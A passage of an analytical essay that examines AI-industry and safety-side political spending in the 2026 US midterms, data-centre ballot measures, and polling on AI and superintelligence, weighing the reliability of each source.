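Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the accelerationists' network, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. NOTUS also names Lonsdale as a donor. The network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* finds only $80.8 million in election filings. The difference may be partly promises that donors did not keep, such as Brockman's, and partly money for an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

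Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to its parent non-profit, Public First Action, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of its super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated its money could not go towards elections. But filings show that Public First Action passed about $24 million to the network's super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Anthropic's gift still helped, because it freed those donors' money for elections.

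The populist groups were smaller. Guardrails Alliance launched in June with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026) puts its budget at $5 million. Tomorrow Together relied more on Democratic donors. Its leaders were Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

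| Network | Spending on candidates in federal filings | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | at least $54 million |
| Public First | $26.4 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | perhaps $14 million at most | none |

The wider estimates come from NDTV Profit and may include issue advertising, state elections and running costs. The last row is Gage's $44.4 million total for safety and populist groups, minus $26.4 million for Public First and about $4 million for its allies.

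Gage's other total, $27.9 million for the whole Tech Right, looks too low. It is almost $10 million less than Citation Needed finds for Leading the Future alone. Both counts draw on federal filings, so they must differ in what they include. Estimates for a single candidate, the South Carolina senator Darline Graham, run from $3.2 million to $5.2 million. Transfers between committees are also easy to count twice. By mid-October Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

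The filings do not always show where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond.

### Twenty-seven million dollars in Manhattan

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the party's June primary effectively chose its representative. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, and groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting him, including $15 million from Public First.

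Leading the Future's advertising hardly argued for accelerationism. It attacked Bores for working at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration agency ICE, even though Lonsdale helped found Palantir. The ads are a strong example for anyone who thinks ideology is an excuse, but a sincere accelerationist who had read the polls could be expected to run them too.

Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Neither AI network had supported him, though the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put in $10 million to support him. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "[I] won't be taking my cues from either of you", and then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

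Leading the Future could still claim to have beaten the author of an AI law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what happens to people who regulate AI without the industry's input. But Lasher was already the favourite, so it is unclear whether the $8 million changed the result. The spending certainly provoked a backlash. OpenAI's employees turned against Brockman after this race, and in October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

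### The November results

Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, which produced an impressive record. When NDTV Profit counted, 41 of its 48 candidates had been elected and two races were undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

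These win rates are very weak evidence of influence, because a network can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

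Gage's verdicts on the November results need some correction.

- She writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, and names three. It also supported Cindy Hyde-Smith in a tight Senate race in Mississippi, which nobody had yet called.
- Public First's "Democrats won", by her account. That is fair for November, but it leaves out Bores, who received four-fifths of what its Democratic arm spent on candidates.
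- The populist groups went "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they beat ten people, nine of them Republicans.

The party of those nine matters because Republicans did very badly in 2026. Democrats won 260 House seats and took nine Senate seats from them, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026), a partisan source, though the figures are easy to check. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time. Because the same national mood affected every race, the chance of all nine losing would be higher still. The groups also chose their targets, and they had good reason to choose Republicans who already looked weak.

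The wave does not explain the tenth defeat, of California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. This is only one race, and he may have lost for other reasons.

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found that campaigns could persuade voters more easily in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party. If they are right, the AI networks were sensible to spend most of their money before the summer.

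Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another large beneficiary of its spending, wants federal guardrails. But the accelerationists need less from Congress than their opponents do. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a network that wants no law, or a weak one, can succeed with the support of a minority of senators.

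### Forty votes against data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres in 41 local measures across ten states. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which draws on complete results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Across the 41 measures, 77% of voters voted against data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). It also says technology companies outspent local campaigners by 100 to one, but that claim comes from a group that opposes data centres.

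The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) has a misleading headline, since by its own count only six or so places voted for outright bans. Many measures apply only to projects above 25 megawatts, or last as little as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

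Citizens' petitions put more than half of these measures on the ballot, and people organise petitions where they are already angry, so the results do not measure national opinion. However, a national survey by the news site Heatmap in August found a similar mood, with 75% opposed to data centres in their own communities. As in Yandle's account, some owners may profit from the restrictions. The National Law Review notes that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents now that competitors will find it harder to build.

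### How much did AI matter to voters?

Three figures on how much AI matters to voters seem to contradict one another. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had surveyed more than 6,000 people by June and ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. A Republican pollster found that AI had driven 1% of votes.

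All three results could be accurate. A voter can call any number of issues "major", so that question produces high figures. It also combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about her electricity bill would say yes even without a view on AI itself. A ranking measures each issue against the others, and people asked what drove their vote usually name only the most important one. The polls were also taken months apart, and AI was rising fast in Blue Rose's ranking.

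The last figure comes closest to measuring how many votes changed, but it includes people who would have chosen the same party anyway. If 1% of voters had switched from Republicans to Democrats because of AI, the gap between the parties would have changed by two percentage points. That is enough to decide a few close House races, but not enough by itself to defeat Graham, whose opponent lost with 46.5% in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

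Many more people dislike AI than base their vote on it. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In the election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected it to do society more harm than good. The questions differed, so the gap of about nine points is not a reliable measure of change.

### What people say about superintelligence

Polls that ask about superintelligence itself are rarer, and campaigners pay for many of them. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

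Gallup's spring 2025 survey of roughly 3,100 Americans had no such sponsor, though it covered AI in general. Of those surveyed, 80% preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

With samples this large, chance accounts for only two or three points of error, but the wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The 64% combines people who want superintelligence never to exist with people who would accept it once it is safe. Amodei could hold the second view without being a prohibitionist, and so could Andreessen if he thought safety would be easy to prove. None of these questions included details of what a ban would involve, so respondents did not have to consider inspectors in data centres, a rival country that carried on, or a cancer treatment that came ten years late. Many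 had probably never thought about superintelligence before the poll, and people often give an opinion when asked, even if they had none.

Pollsters could test how firm this support is by randomly assigning people different versions of the question. Some would hear only the proposal, while others would also hear that it might delay medicines or that China might refuse to join. A sample of citizens could also spend a weekend questioning Yudkowsky and LeCun, and answer the same questions before and after. If support for a ban stayed near 60% in both tests, prohibitionists could fairly claim to speak for the public. For now, they can claim only that the public wants caution, which technocrats can claim too.

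### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Donors and politicians are divided by party over AI. Leading the Future describes itself as bipartisan and spent $10.3 million supporting Democrats, but it also spent $8.2 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Many winning Democrats campaigned against the technology companies, and some now promise investigations. Public First tried to build support in both parties, but most of its Republicans in competitive races lost, so fewer Republicans in Congress will owe it anything.

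Ordinary voters have moved differently. In November 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, so party no longer predicted the answer. In 2026 Trump spent months trying to persuade Americans to let the industry build, yet most Republicans still opposed a data centre near them.

Voters' attitudes to AI still cut across party lines, but politicians are increasingly dividing by party. Voters may follow, because they often adopt their party's position once its leaders disagree clearly with the other side, especially on subjects they know little about. Opinion on data centres may take longer to split by party than opinion on superintelligence, because people can hear the noise and see their electricity bills for themselves. On superintelligence, most voters have only politicians and experts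 to go by.

Pollsters could detect the change as it happens by asking the same people the same questions every few months. Researchers could also tell some respondents that Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, others that Bannon signed a call for one, and the rest nothing about who supports it. A large difference between the groups would mean that party loyalty could start to decide people's views on a ban. Some of the evidence already exists for data centres. Almost 20 Ohio communities voted on limits on them on the same day as they chose between Husted and the Democrat Sherrod Brown for the Senate, and the precinct returns would show whether the places where Husted was strongest also backed the limits.
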